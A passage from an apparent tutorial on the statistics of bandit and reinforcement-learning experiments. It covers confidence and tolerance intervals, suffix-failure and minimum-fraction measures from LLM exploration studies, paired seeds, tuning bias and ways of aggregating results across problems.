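Both intervals for the mean can cover it much less often than their nominal level when regret is skewed. In the earlier example, algorithm A has a true mean regret of 79.2. If no run fails, the Student-t and bootstrap intervals both contain only the value 40. They contain the true mean only if at least one run fails, so a nominal 95% interval covers it 18% of the time with ten runs and about 64% of the time with 50. The intervals that missed DQN's mean on PuddleWorld did so for the same reason.

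The interval that did contain DQN's mean there was a sample Bernstein interval, which assumes only that the results lie within a known range. One common version is

x̄ ± ( s · √(2L/N) + 3RL/N )

where R is the width of the range and L = ln(3/0.05), about 4.1, for 95% confidence. In the ten-run example R is 500, so the second term alone is about 614 and the interval covers every possible value from 0 to 500. With 1,000 runs and the same standard deviation, the interval would be about ±19, compared with ±9 for Student-t.

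The Bernstein interval is wide because it has to hold even if the algorithm has rare, disastrous runs that the sample missed. On PuddleWorld, the bootstrap detected the difference with 30 runs, while the Bernstein interval needed as many as 1,000. The bootstrap needs fewer runs because it treats the sample as if it contained everything the algorithm can do, but 30 runs of algorithm A would include no failure 55% of the time. Patterson and colleagues still recommend the bootstrap as the default, and suggest checking the distribution to see whether a Student-t interval is justified.

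### Intervals that assume nothing about the shape

The range from the lowest run to the highest is an exact confidence interval for the median, whatever the shape of the regret distribution. Each run is equally likely to fall above or below the true median, so the range misses it only if all N runs fall on the same side, which has probability 2 × (1/2)^N.

With five runs, the chance that the full range misses the median is 1/16, so the range covers the median 93.75% of the time. The data provide no wider interval, so five runs cannot give a 95% interval for the median without further assumptions. With six runs, the chance of a miss falls to 1/32 and coverage rises to 96.9%.

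With more runs, the interval can leave out the extremes. The range from the second-lowest to the second-highest run misses the median only if at most one run falls below the median or at most one falls above it. For ten runs, that probability is 2 × (1 + 10)/1,024, or 2.1%, so the interval from the second to the ninth value has about 98% coverage. The interval from the third to the eighth value has 89% coverage. With 100 runs, the interval from the 40th to the 61st value has at least 95% coverage. Ties in regret can only increase coverage.

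Like the median itself, these intervals do not show how bad the failed runs are.

A tolerance interval covers more of the distribution, and a similar argument gives the number of runs it needs. Sorted by regret, N runs divide the probability of all possible runs into N + 1 pieces, and for a continuous distribution each piece behaves like any other. The share outside the observed range is the lowest piece plus the highest. It therefore has the same distribution as the two highest pieces together, which make up the share above the second-highest run. That share is larger than 10% only if at most one of the N runs lands in the top 10% of the distribution. The probability of this is

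0.9^N + N × 0.1 × 0.9^(N−1)

With 45 runs it is 5.2%, and with 46 runs it is 4.8%. It therefore takes 46 runs before the range from lowest to highest holds 90% of all runs with 95% confidence. The numbers for other shares are:

| Share of all runs inside the range | Runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 |
| 70% | 14 |
| 80% | 22 |
| 90% | 46 |
| 95% | 93 |
| 99% | 473 |

If only the upper end matters, as it often does for regret, the number of runs needed is the same as for seeing at least one run beyond the quantile, so 29 runs are enough for the 90% quantile.

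The 50 runs that Patterson and colleagues used for their 90% tolerance interval are just above the minimum. Paul and Nema (2023), in *Understanding the effect of varying amounts of replay per step*, used the same method with 30 DQN agents on Mountain Car and described the resulting interval as containing at least 90% of runs with 95% confidence. Unless more is known about the distribution, even the full range of 30 runs does so with only 82% confidence. The difference may come from the method, which works out how many runs should fall outside the middle 90% of the distribution. With 30 runs, there is a 96% chance that at least one does, but the argument above requires at least two.

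Their main finding does not depend on the exact confidence level. When the agent replayed stored experience more often per step, both the confidence interval and the tolerance interval became narrower. The narrower confidence interval means that the average was estimated more precisely, and the narrower tolerance interval means that the agents themselves were more alike. Few papers plot both intervals, but both were needed to reach these two conclusions.

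A valid tolerance interval can also miss rare failures. With 46 runs of algorithm A, there is a 39% chance that every run has a regret of 40, in which case the interval is 40 to 40. That interval contains at least 90% of all runs but excludes the 2% that reach 2,000. Authors usually calculate these bands separately for each round, so a 90% band can contain 90% of the values at every round even though many individual curves leave it at some point.

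### Interval width at two, three and five runs

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, measured how quickly confidence intervals narrow in practice. CRAX is a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning in which simulated robots have to earn rewards while keeping a separate cost low. It runs on graphics processors, which made it practical to train eight algorithms with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. The researchers expressed half the width of the 95% interval as a percentage of the mean, and averaged this over the algorithms and over both reward and cost.

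Averaged over the tasks, the interval's half-width was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. It narrowed more slowly after that, and the main results used ten seeds.

Much of this pattern comes from the interval formula. At a fixed standard deviation, the half-width of a Student-t interval is 9.0 standard deviations with two runs, 2.5 with three, 1.2 with five, 0.72 with ten and 0.47 with 20. Any well-behaved data would therefore show the width falling steeply up to five runs and more slowly afterwards. Tomilin and colleagues consider the gain from further seeds small on most tasks, but by the formula, going from five to 20 runs still cuts the width by more than half. That reduction can determine whether a comparison of two algorithms that differ by 10% is conclusive.

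The averages don't show how much the half-width varied between tasks. With ten seeds, it was about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest. On the hardest tasks it was still about 30% with 20 seeds, because the agent occasionally failed to learn a useful policy. Doubling the seeds should have cut the width by about a third, so the sample standard deviation must have grown as more runs failed. The standard error of regret with a 1/x tail behaves the same way.

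On two tasks, Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree. For a single algorithm with normally distributed scores, this would happen only about 3.5% of the time, and it should be rarer still for an average over eight algorithms. Such a rare result suggests that the first three seeds missed some unusual runs, which a reader could not have known from the narrow interval alone.

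### What bandit papers print

Papers on bandits vary in what they print, and some choices allow a reader to work out more than others.

Urteaga and Wiggins (2019), in *(Sequential) Importance Sampling Bandits*, tested algorithms for problems in which the best arm changes over time. According to the captions of their regret plots, the line is the mean and the shaded band is the standard deviation. The text reports 1,000 runs, so the standard error is about 1/32 of the standard deviation, and two curves may have clearly different means even if their bands overlap heavily. Readers cannot tell from the band whether the spread comes from all the runs or from a few very bad ones. The paper defines regret using the rewards themselves instead of the arms' means, so if the plots follow that definition, the band also includes reward noise.

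The same paper compares two models on a news recommendation task, one in which the articles' appeal is fixed and one in which it changes over time. Its table lists their click-through rates as 0.0670 +/- 0.0088 and 0.0655 +/- 0.0082, but doesn't explain the "+/-". If it means the standard deviation over 1,000 runs, as in the plots, the difference of 0.0015 is about four times its standard error, and the fixed model is better. If it means the standard error, the difference is only about an eighth of its standard error, which is too small to show which model is better.

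*Online learning in bandits with predicted context* (Guo, Xu and Murphy, 2023) studies a learner that sees only a noisy version of each context. A table in the main text gives only averages over 100 runs, and the appendix repeats it with standard deviations. In a simulation based on a mobile-health study of physical activity, the average regret per round is 0.085 for their algorithm, MEB, 0.087 for a simpler version of it and 0.309 for Thompson sampling. The main table doesn't show whether MEB's lead of 0.002 over the simpler version could be due to chance. The appendix gives standard deviations of 0.0112 and 0.0116 for these two, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.0016, and the lead is too small to rule out chance.

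A standard deviation also limits how bad the worst run can be. In a sample of N runs, no run can lie more than (N − 1)/√N standard deviations from the average, which is 9.9 for 100 runs. The worst of the 100 MEB runs therefore had an average regret of at most 0.085 + 9.9 × 0.0112, or about 0.196. Every MEB run did better than Thompson sampling did on average, which the averages alone could not show. The limit is less useful for large samples because it grows with N, reaching almost 32 standard deviations for 1,000 runs.

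*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested language models on three-armed bandit problems in which the arms had meaningful names. A flattering name, such as "Phenomenal", sometimes belonged to the best arm and sometimes to the worst. The results table gives average regret to two decimal places, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means choosing the worst arm in every round. Each language-model average comes from ten runs and the UCB1 baseline's from 10,000, but the table has no measure of spread.

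Some of these averages are still informative because regret cannot exceed 1. In a clothing recommendation task with rank labels that pointed to the wrong arm, the model OLMo had an average regret of 1.00 over ten runs. An average that rounds to 1.00 is at least 0.995, so all ten runs went badly, each with a regret of at least 0.95.

Averages in the middle of the scale are harder to interpret. When the prompt described the task as a bandit problem, OLMo's average was 0.28 with helpful sentiment names and 0.51 with misleading ones. An average of 0.51 could come from ten similar runs, or from five that found the best arm at once and five that never left the worst one. If the runs in both conditions were split between these two extremes, the standard deviations would be about 0.47 and 0.53, and the difference of 0.23 would be about one standard error. If the runs were similar, the same difference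 would be conclusive. Austin and colleagues call the small number of runs a major limitation and say that conclusive statistical claims need more experiments. Printing all ten values for each condition would have required no extra computing.

### The wheel bandit

Some benchmarks have a large spread by design. *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) introduced the wheel bandit to test how well algorithms explore when good rewards are rare. According to Urteaga and Wiggins, the study found that neural networks with approximate uncertainty estimates did poorly on bandit problems, even though such methods succeed in supervised learning.

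Each context is a random point in a disc of radius 1. One of the five actions is safe and gives a reward of about 1.2 everywhere. Inside an inner circle of radius δ, the other four give about 1.0, so the safe action is best. In the outer ring, one of those four gives about 50, and which one depends on the quarter of the disc. The ring contains a share 1 − δ² of the contexts, or about 10% if δ = 0.95 and 2% if δ = 0.99. An algorithm that settles on the safe action incurs a regret of about 48.8 every time a context falls in the ring.

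A simple calculation shows why runs differ so much. Suppose a learner tries the right action on 1% of its visits to each quarter of the ring until it first sees the reward of 50, and always chooses that action there afterwards. The number of missed rewards in one quarter then has a mean of 99 and a standard deviation of about 99, because the standard deviation of the wait for a rare event is about equal to its mean. Over four independent quarters, the mean quadruples to 396 and the standard deviation doubles to 199. Regret therefore has a mean of about 19,300 and a standard deviation of about 9,700, or about half the mean.

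This holds for any small rate of exploration, provided the run is long enough to find all four rewards. If the run ends first, some quarters remain undiscovered and the horizon limits the loss. An algorithm that keeps exploring for many rounds after finding the rewards would have a smaller relative spread, since the extra exploration adds a similar loss to every run.

With a standard deviation of half the mean, a 95% Student-t interval is about ±62% of the mean with five runs and ±36% with ten. Narrowing it to ±10% takes about 100 runs.

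## Counting failed runs when runs are expensive

A run of UCB1 takes a fraction of a second, so a researcher can easily do 100 runs, or 10,000. A language model has to answer a prompt in every round, so N runs of T rounds take N × T queries for each combination of model, prompt and problem. Ten runs of 100 rounds take 1,000 queries, and 1,000 runs, a common number for classical baselines, would take 100,000.

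If the prompt lists every earlier choice and reward, queries also get longer during a run, and providers charge by the amount of text. The prompts contain about 5,000 lines of history in total over 100 rounds and about 20,000 over 200, so doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the cost of the history.

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, had GPT-4o imitate Thompson sampling, with three queries per round. They put the cost of one 100-round run at about $1. They ran classic Thompson sampling 1,000 times and each of four versions of their own method 20 times. Running all four versions 1,000 times would have cost about $4,000 instead of $80. Better models can make repeated runs even less practical. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) found that frontier reasoning models did better than other models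 from the same providers, but were often slow, expensive or both.

### Two statistics for short experiments

The usual way of coping with so few runs comes from Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues' *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024). They tested the June 2023 releases of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo and a compressed 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Their method is still used, but the failure rates they reported are for models now more than three years old.

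Their main problem has five arms that pay 1 or 0. The best arm pays with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4, a gap of 0.2. Each run lasts 100 rounds. The prompt describes the arms as buttons. It can also hint at the need to explore, replace the raw history with each arm's pull count and average, ask for step-by-step reasoning, or ask for a probability distribution over the arms instead of a single choice. A configuration is a prompt together with a temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. GPT-3.5 got 20 runs per configuration. GPT-4, which cost about ten times as much, got 10 runs in each of ten configurations. UCB, Thompson sampling and greedy got 1,000 runs each.

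At this scale, total reward is too noisy to separate good configurations from bad ones. Reward noise alone has a standard deviation of about 5 payouts over 100 rounds, while always choosing the best arm earns only 20 more payouts on average than never choosing it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore looked for signs of long-term failure that appear even in short runs.

The first sign is a suffix failure. For a run r and a round t, SuffFail(t, r) is 1 if the run never chooses the best arm in rounds t to T, and 0 otherwise. The suffix-failure frequency is the average over runs:

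SuffFailFreq(t) = (1/N) Σᵣ SuffFail(t, r)

The paper's tables report the share of failed runs at t = T/2, so a 100-round run counts as a failure if it never chooses the best arm from round 50 to the end.

Some configurations failed in the opposite way, by spreading their choices almost evenly until the end. To detect this, let fₐ(t, r) be the fraction of the first t rounds in which run r chose arm a. The minimum fraction is

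MinFrac(t) = (1/N) Σᵣ minₐ fₐ(t, r)

MinFrac finds the least-chosen arm's share of pulls in each run and then averages across runs, so the least-chosen arm can differ from run to run. With K arms, MinFrac cannot exceed 1/K, so the paper multiplies it by K to get a number between 0 and 1. Over 100 rounds with five arms, a scaled value of 0.05 means that the least-chosen arm got one pull. Taking the arms in rotation would give 1, and choosing at random would give about 0.74 because some arms usually get fewer pulls than others by chance. A high value is normal early in a run, but it is a warning sign if it stays high while the classical algorithms' values fall.

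### High median reward with frequent failures

In its GPT-4 results on this problem, the paper rescales reward so that 0 is the expected reward from never choosing the best arm and 1 is the expected reward from always choosing it.

| Agent | Runs | Median rescaled reward | Suffix failures from round 50 | Scaled minimum fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1,000 | 0.47 | 1% | 0.28 |
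| UCB | 1,000 | 0.55 | 2% | 0.18 |
| Greedy | 1,000 | 0.40 | 48% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, temperature 0 | 10 | 0.63 | 50% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, temperature 1 | 10 | 0.70 | 40% | 0.04 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, distribution over arms | 10 | 0.33 | 0% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, hint, summary and reasoning | 10 | 0.68 | 30% | 0.09 |
| GPT-4, the same with a final reminder to reason | 10 | 0.47 | 0% | 0.33 |

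With the basic prompt, GPT-4's median rewards of 0.63 and 0.70 were higher than those of both UCB and Thompson sampling, but in 50% and 40% of those runs, respectively, it never chose the best arm in the second half. Krishnamurthy and colleagues count only the configuration in the last row as a success, and its median reward of 0.47 equals Thompson sampling's. Four of the ten GPT-4 configurations had a higher median reward than UCB, and those four failed in 30% to 60% of their runs.

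GPT-4 explored little with the basic prompt, as measured by the minimum fraction. At temperature 0, the least-chosen arm got about 0.6 pulls on average, so in at least three of the ten runs GPT-4 left at least one of the five arms untried.

Part of the explanation is that GPT-4's runs fell into two groups, those where it almost always chose the best arm and those where it hardly ever did. If it commits early to the best arm, it earns about 60 payouts in 100 rounds, compared with about 40 if it commits to another arm. When 40% of runs fail, the median comes from the successful group.

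The short horizon matters just as much. Suppose an agent commits to one arm from the start and picks the wrong one in half of its runs. On average, it earns 10 fewer payouts than always choosing the best arm over 100 rounds, 20 fewer over 200 and 50 fewer over 500. UCB's median run fell short by about 9 payouts at 100 rounds and 12 at 200, and Thompson sampling's by about 11 and 16. At 100 rounds, an agent that fails half the time therefore loses about as much as one that explores properly. Neither reporting the mean instead of the median nor adding a thousand runs would have solved this problem, because the expected rewards really are that close.

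The noise makes it harder still. The difference between 0.63 and 0.47 is about three payouts in 100 rounds. Even if all runs had the same expected reward, the standard error would be about 2 payouts for the median of ten runs and about 3 for the difference between two such medians.

To test whether suffix failures predict poor results later, Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran the basic prompt at temperature 0 for 500 rounds, 20 times. That took 10,000 queries, as many as the ten GPT-4 configurations on the 100-round problem combined. More than 60% of the runs ended in suffix failures, and the average reward now fell well below that of UCB and Thompson sampling. This supports the measure, although it is only one check of one configuration.

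They also ran the successful configuration 40 more times for 200 rounds each, alongside a variant that saw the raw history instead of the summary. One of the 40 runs failed with the summary, and five failed with the raw history. The variant with more failures again had the higher median reward, 0.65 against 0.54. Greedy's median reward was 0.60 in this experiment, slightly above Thompson sampling's 0.59, although greedy failed in 47% of its runs.

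### What ten runs can establish

Each run either has a suffix failure or does not, so the number of failures in N independent runs follows a binomial distribution. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval contains every failure rate for which the probability of at least as many failures as observed and the probability of at most as many are both at least 2.5%.

| Failed runs | 95% interval for the true failure rate |
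|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% |
| 1 of 40 | 0.1% to 13% |
| 5 of 40 | 4% to 27% |

If only the upper limit matters, the whole 5% can go on that side, and ten runs without a failure then rule out failure rates above about 26%. An agent that fails one time in five would get through ten runs without a failure 11% of the time. GPT-4's successful configuration was one of three, out of ten, that had no failures, so the 40 new runs were worth doing. They lowered the upper limit to 13%, still far above the 1% or 2% of the classical algorithms.

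Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a failure rate, but they can show that two rates differ. Suppose one configuration fails in 5 of 10 runs and another in none. If both had the same true rate, the chance that all five failures would be in the first set is C(10,5)/C(20,5) = 252/15,504, or 1.6%. Including the equally likely case where all five are in the second set gives the two-sided p-value of Fisher's exact test, about 3%. With four failures against none, the p-value is 9%, so five is the smallest number of failures against none that is significant at the usual 5% level. Even if the true rates were 50% and zero, only 62% of such experiments would produce a significant result.

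This test gives a p-value of about 0.20 for the comparison between the summary and the raw history, where the counts are five failures in 40 against one in 40. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that removing the summary leads to fundamentally different behaviour, and they may be right, but the counts alone do not establish it.

Comparing a model with a classical algorithm takes fewer runs, because the classical algorithm's failure rate comes from 1,000 runs and is nearly exact. If GPT-4 failed in 2% of runs, as UCB does, two or more failures in ten runs would happen only 1.6% of the time.

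These sample sizes are too small to reliably detect small differences in failure rate between two language models. An experiment needs about 200 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 10% and 20%. At 100 rounds per run, that is 20,000 queries per model. Detecting a difference between 5% and 10% with the same probability takes about 430 runs of each model.

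Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, found the same difficulty outside bandits. They restarted GPT-5.6 agents from points where a task had already gone wrong and tried each of three recovery actions eight times. Using a cautious method to certify the best action, 128 runs per action were nearly always enough when the success rates differed by 40 percentage points, but even 512 were almost never enough when they differed by 6. The paper also gives a reason to print the counts. For one of the models, two independent sets of runs agreed on the best action 85% of the time, but only because every action had failed in both.

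### Objections to the measure

The cut-off at half the horizon is arbitrary, and it affects the result. Moving it later can raise the frequency of failure but never lower it, since a run that never plays the best arm from round 50 onwards also never plays it from round 75 onwards. Plotting the frequency for every t, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues do for selected configurations, avoids choosing a cut-off, but curves are harder to compare than single numbers.

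A run counted as a suffix failure may only be slow, and could return to the best arm after the horizon. Thompson sampling never stops trying an arm for good, yet 1% of its 100-round runs counted as suffix failures. At 200 rounds, with the cut-off at 100, none did. UCB's rate stayed at 2%, and some of those failures may be permanent. The paper uses a simplified UCB whose bonus is 1/√n for an arm with n pulls, without the usual term that grows with time. If the best arm gives a reward of 0 on its first seven pulls, its score is 0.38, below another arm's average reward of 0.4, and the algorithm may never go back to it.

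The opposite error, missing a failed run, is probably more common, because a single accidental pull of the best arm keeps a run out of the count. An ε-greedy algorithm chooses at random in a fraction ε of rounds and is otherwise greedy. With ε = 0.1 and five arms, an algorithm stuck on a worse arm still pulls the best one in 2% of rounds, so a stuck run has a 64% chance of being missed over the second half of 100 rounds. In the 300-round experiments of Chen and colleagues, ε-greedy had no suffix failures, whereas greedy had them in 25% of runs, but ε-greedy still earned less on average. A language model at a high temperature could also avoid suffix failures through accidental pulls.

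The minimum fraction has a similar weakness because its normal level depends on the problem. *EVOLvE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) extended the setting to 20 arms, among other changes. Over 100 rounds with 20 arms, choosing at random would give a scaled value of about 0.3, which is what Thompson sampling gets with five arms. The minimum fraction is therefore meaningful only when compared with that of a classical algorithm on the same problem.

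Both statistics also don't measure how much reward a failure loses. With a fixed gap of 0.2, every suffix failure loses 0.2 per round. But if a benchmark draws new arms for each run, the best arm may be barely better than the next one, so a suffix failure may lose very little. Counting suffix failures also requires knowing which arm is best, which limits it to simulations.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tried a test that avoids full runs and takes 50 queries instead of 1,000. They generated 50 histories of 30 rounds, showed each one to the model and recorded only its next choice. The results depended heavily on which algorithm had generated the histories. UCB chose the least-tried arm 46% of the time on randomly generated histories and 9% of the time on histories it had generated. Two GPT-3.5 configurations that failed in full runs looked normal on this test.

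### Trained agents and newer models

Later studies have used the two statistics for the reason they were invented. Arumugam and Griffiths write that 20 runs are too few for sweeping claims about which method is better, so they use both statistics to judge the quality of exploration instead. At the best temperature setting, their GPT-4o version of Thompson sampling had lower regret over 100 rounds than the classic algorithm. At lower temperatures it behaved more like the greedy algorithm. Even where this did little harm within 100 rounds, they expected regret to keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

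Chen and colleagues used the suffix-failure frequency to examine an improvement in average regret more closely. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and tested each agent on 64 runs of 300 rounds, because the tens of thousands of runs usual for classical algorithms would have taken too much compute. They trained their best-performing agent by rewarding it whenever its choice matched UCB's.

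| Agent (7 billion parameters) | Rounds on the best arm | Suffix failures from round 150 | Runs out of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 63.1% | 0% | 0 |
| UCB | 80.6% | 4.7% | 3 |
| Model trained to match UCB | 85.7% | 9.4% | 6 |

Five of the trained model's six failed runs had left the best arm for good by round 50. Training also changed the distribution of best-arm choices from roughly bell-shaped to two-peaked. The model had no failed runs before training, and Fisher's test on that difference gives a p-value of about 0.03, so training fairly clearly introduced failures. The teacher had three failed runs. Comparing those with the trained model's six gives a p-value of about 0.5, so the data do not show that the trained model fails more often than its teacher.

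The model's written reasoning suggests a cause. Late in a run, UCB nearly always picks the arm with the best average, so an agent can collect most of the training reward by being greedy. On problems with 0-or-1 rewards, the trained model settled on a score of the form average + C/√n, which has the same flaw as the simplified UCB above. If C is 0.5, as in the teacher's formula, an arm whose first two rewards are 0 scores 0.35, which is low enough for the agent to abandon it permanently for an arm that succeeds 40% of the time.

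Some of these failures may have added little regret. Each run on the problems in the table drew five new arms. If the arm means had a standard deviation of 1, which fits the rewards the agents earned, the best two arms were within 0.1 of each other in about one run in nine. Abandoning the best arm is easiest and least harmful in those runs. Reporting the regret of the failed runs along with their number would show how serious the failures were.

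Counts of suffix failures are less common in tests of newer models. Austin and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and two open models of about 32 billion parameters in 2026, and reported regret and the number of different arms tried. In their main table the rewards have no noise, so an agent that has tried all three arms once knows which is best, and the number of arms tried gives much the same information as a count of suffix failures. When the arms had meaningless names, Gemini's regret equalled UCB1's, at 0.15 of the maximum. Failures are evidently no longer the norm on simple problems, although ten runs per condition could easily have missed a failure rate of 10% or 20%.

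Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, still found two peaks in a different setting. An agent handed each arithmetic question to one of two peers, which answered correctly with fixed probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. The prompt included each peer's record and a note that a peer with few attempts might deserve more. Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each played 30 runs of 50 rounds. Each model chose the better peer almost never or almost always in many of its runs, while UCB's choices had a single peak, leaning towards the better peer.

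With a gap of 0.1 and 50 rounds, finding the better peer is largely luck, and a run loses at most 5 correct answers in expectation. The histogram is therefore better evidence of early commitment than of large losses. A variant where the first peer was right 10% of the time and the second 50% gives stronger evidence. Qwen still gave nearly all its questions to the first peer in many of those runs. GPT-5 explored more than the other two models but also often settled on one peer.

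In a further experiment with Qwen and success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, Choi and colleagues counted a run as locked in if the agent chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds. The rate was 50% with the ordinary prompt, 23% when the prompt contained the UCB formula, and zero when a calculator supplied the UCB scores. This measure has an advantage over suffix failures because one stray choice of the better peer doesn't by itself stop a run from being counted. But an agent that tossed a coin in every round would count as locked in 38% of the time, so the rate can't be used to tell whether an agent is stuck or never settled on either peer.

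## Comparing algorithms across runs and problems

Most benchmarks exist to choose between algorithms, so the uncertainty that matters is in the difference between their average regrets. When two algorithms have N independent runs each, this difference has a standard error of √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/N), where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of each algorithm's regret in a single run. A researcher who controls the simulator can often reduce this error without adding runs by using the same random draws for both algorithms.

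### Paired runs

Suppose a benchmark draws new arms for every run, so that some runs are harder than others. Two algorithms play the same five draws:

| Draw | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret of the first algorithm | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 110 |
| Regret of the second algorithm | 34 | 55 | 73 | 96 | 112 |
| Difference | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 |

The second algorithm's regret is 4 higher on average. If the ten runs were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 20, and the data would say almost nothing. But the second algorithm did worse on every draw by a similar amount, and the standard error of the paired differences is 0.7. In general, the variance of the average difference between paired runs is

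(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) / N

where ρ is the correlation between the two algorithms' regrets across the shared draws, here 0.999. With ρ = 0 pairing changes nothing, and with a negative ρ it makes the comparison less precise.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured the gain from pairing seeds in an economic simulator where a government learns a tax policy for 100 households. He trained the government on the same 22 seeds with and without a universal basic income. In one condition, the basic income lowered wealth inequality by 0.039 on the Gini scale, which runs from 0 to 1. The paired 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same 44 runs as independent gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. The correlation ρ between paired outcomes was above 0.9 in five of the six cases he lists and 0.68 in the other. When both groups of runs have the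 same spread, matching the precision of paired runs takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as many independent runs, which is about 3 times as many at 0.68 and 10 times as many at 0.9.

*Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques*, a 2013 paper on factory and call-centre simulations, repeats a textbook warning that the only way to learn how much shared random numbers reduce variance is to run everything again without them. This seems too pessimistic, because sharing seeds does not change how either algorithm's own regret varies. The two standard deviations and the correlation from the paired runs are therefore enough to estimate what independent runs would have given.

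### Why bandits gain less from pairing

In a bandit problem with fixed arms, algorithms can share the same rewards if the simulator draws a table in advance with one reward for every arm in every round. Giving both programs the same seed may not achieve this, because their random streams stop matching as soon as one algorithm draws an extra number. For the earlier example of arms with means of 0.9 and 0.8, over 20,000 rounds, reward noise gives the difference between two independent runs' total rewards a standard deviation of about 60. With a shared table, the noise cancels in every round where both algorithms choose the same arm. If each pulls the worse arm 300 times, their choices differ in at most 600 rounds, and the standard deviation from reward noise falls to at most about 12.

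That is a large gain for realised regret, but pseudo-regret already excludes reward noise. Its remaining variation comes from the algorithms' choices, and pairing removes only the part that moves both algorithms' regret in the same direction. The algorithms may see the same rewards for the first pull or two, but after that they try the best arm in different rounds and read different entries of the table. *DC-Ada* (2026), which uses shared random numbers to tune robot teams, describes the typical favourable case as a small change to a controller that leaves its path through the simulation much the same. Two settings of one bandit algorithm may behave that similarly, but UCB and Thompson sampling probably don't.

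It helps somewhat if the simulator's table lists rewards by pull, so that the third pull of an arm always gives that arm's third reward. Both algorithms then get the same early rewards from the best arm, whenever they first pull it, so failures caused by a run of early zeros are more likely to affect both together. The distribution of each algorithm's regret is unchanged.

Pairing also does little when one algorithm is much more variable than the other. Algorithm A, which fails in 2% of runs, has a standard deviation of 274. If it were compared with an algorithm whose standard deviation is 10, even a perfect correlation would leave 93% of the variance of the difference. Pairing has no effect when A is compared with algorithm B, whose regret never varies. *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026)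 paired all its main comparisons of regret, but its estimate of the difference between two kinds of exploration bonus was still −520 ± 523 in one condition and 286 ± 431 in another.

### Tuning on the runs that are reported

Comparisons are also biased when a researcher tries many settings and reports the best one's regret from the same runs used to choose it. Suppose a new algorithm has 20 settings that all have an expected regret of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 between runs. With five runs each, the average for a setting has a standard error of 8.9, and the lowest of the 20 averages would be about 1.9 standard errors below 100, giving a reported regret of about 83. A baseline with the same expected regret and one default setting would have a reported regret of about 100, so the new algorithm would appear to be 17% better even though the two are equal.

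Fresh runs of the chosen setting average 100 again. Patterson and colleagues recommend this two-stage procedure, along with a check that the best setting isn't at the edge of the range tried. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) reports that they suggest three runs per setting for the first stage. Three runs give a noisy choice, since a setting that fails in 20% of runs would show no failures in three runs 51% of the time. The failures would then appear in the second stage, but the better setting may already have been discarded.

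The bias is smaller when all settings use the same seeds, because luck common to all of them gives none an advantage. In the example, a correlation of 0.9 between settings would cut the bias from 17 to about 5.

### Several problems at once

Comparing algorithms on more than one problem requires choosing how to combine the results. Suppose we run algorithms C and D on three problems and divide each regret by the regret of choosing arms at random, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than random.

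| Problem | Algorithm C | Algorithm D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 in 80% of runs, 0.80 in 20% | always 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.05 in 80% of runs, 0.80 in 20% | always 0.10 |
| 3 | always 0.30 | always 0.60 |

On average C has 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30. With enough runs to know these values exactly, the usual summaries disagree:

| Summary over the three problems | C | D | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average regret, relative to random choice | 0.23 | 0.27 | C |
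| Average regret, relative to the better algorithm on each problem | 1.67 | 1.33 | D |
| Problems won on average regret | 1 | 2 | D |
| Share of runs with regret of 0.10 or less | 53% | 67% | D |
| Share of runs with regret of 0.30 or less | 87% | 67% | C |
| Chance of lower regret on a random problem and run | 87% | 13% | C |

The top two rows differ only in what each regret was divided by. Dividing by random choice's regret gives most weight to problem 3, where the algorithms are furthest apart, while dividing by the better algorithm's regret treats 0.20 against 0.10 as equally bad as 0.60 against 0.30.

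Counting wins ignores the size of each difference. The two shares of runs are points on a performance profile, a curve that gives the share of all runs with regret at or below each level. Here the curves cross, so neither algorithm is better at every level. The last row gives the probability of improvement, which is the chance that a random run of C beats a random run of D, averaged over problems. It also ignores the size of differences, and it counts individual runs, so C's failures on problems 1 and 2 barely affect it. By this measure, algorithm A beats B 98% of the time, even though A has higher expected regret.

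Papers also report average ranks, which are more informative alongside the number of first places. *PFN-TS* (2026) tested a new form of Thompson sampling on eight datasets and reports an average rank of 1.88 and the lowest regret on six. The eight ranks therefore total 15, and the six first places leave 9 for the other two datasets. Barring ties, the method came fifth or worse on at least one of them. The paper names Shuttle, a dataset with seven arms and very uneven rewards, as the one where it was far from the best.

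### The contextual bandit bake-off

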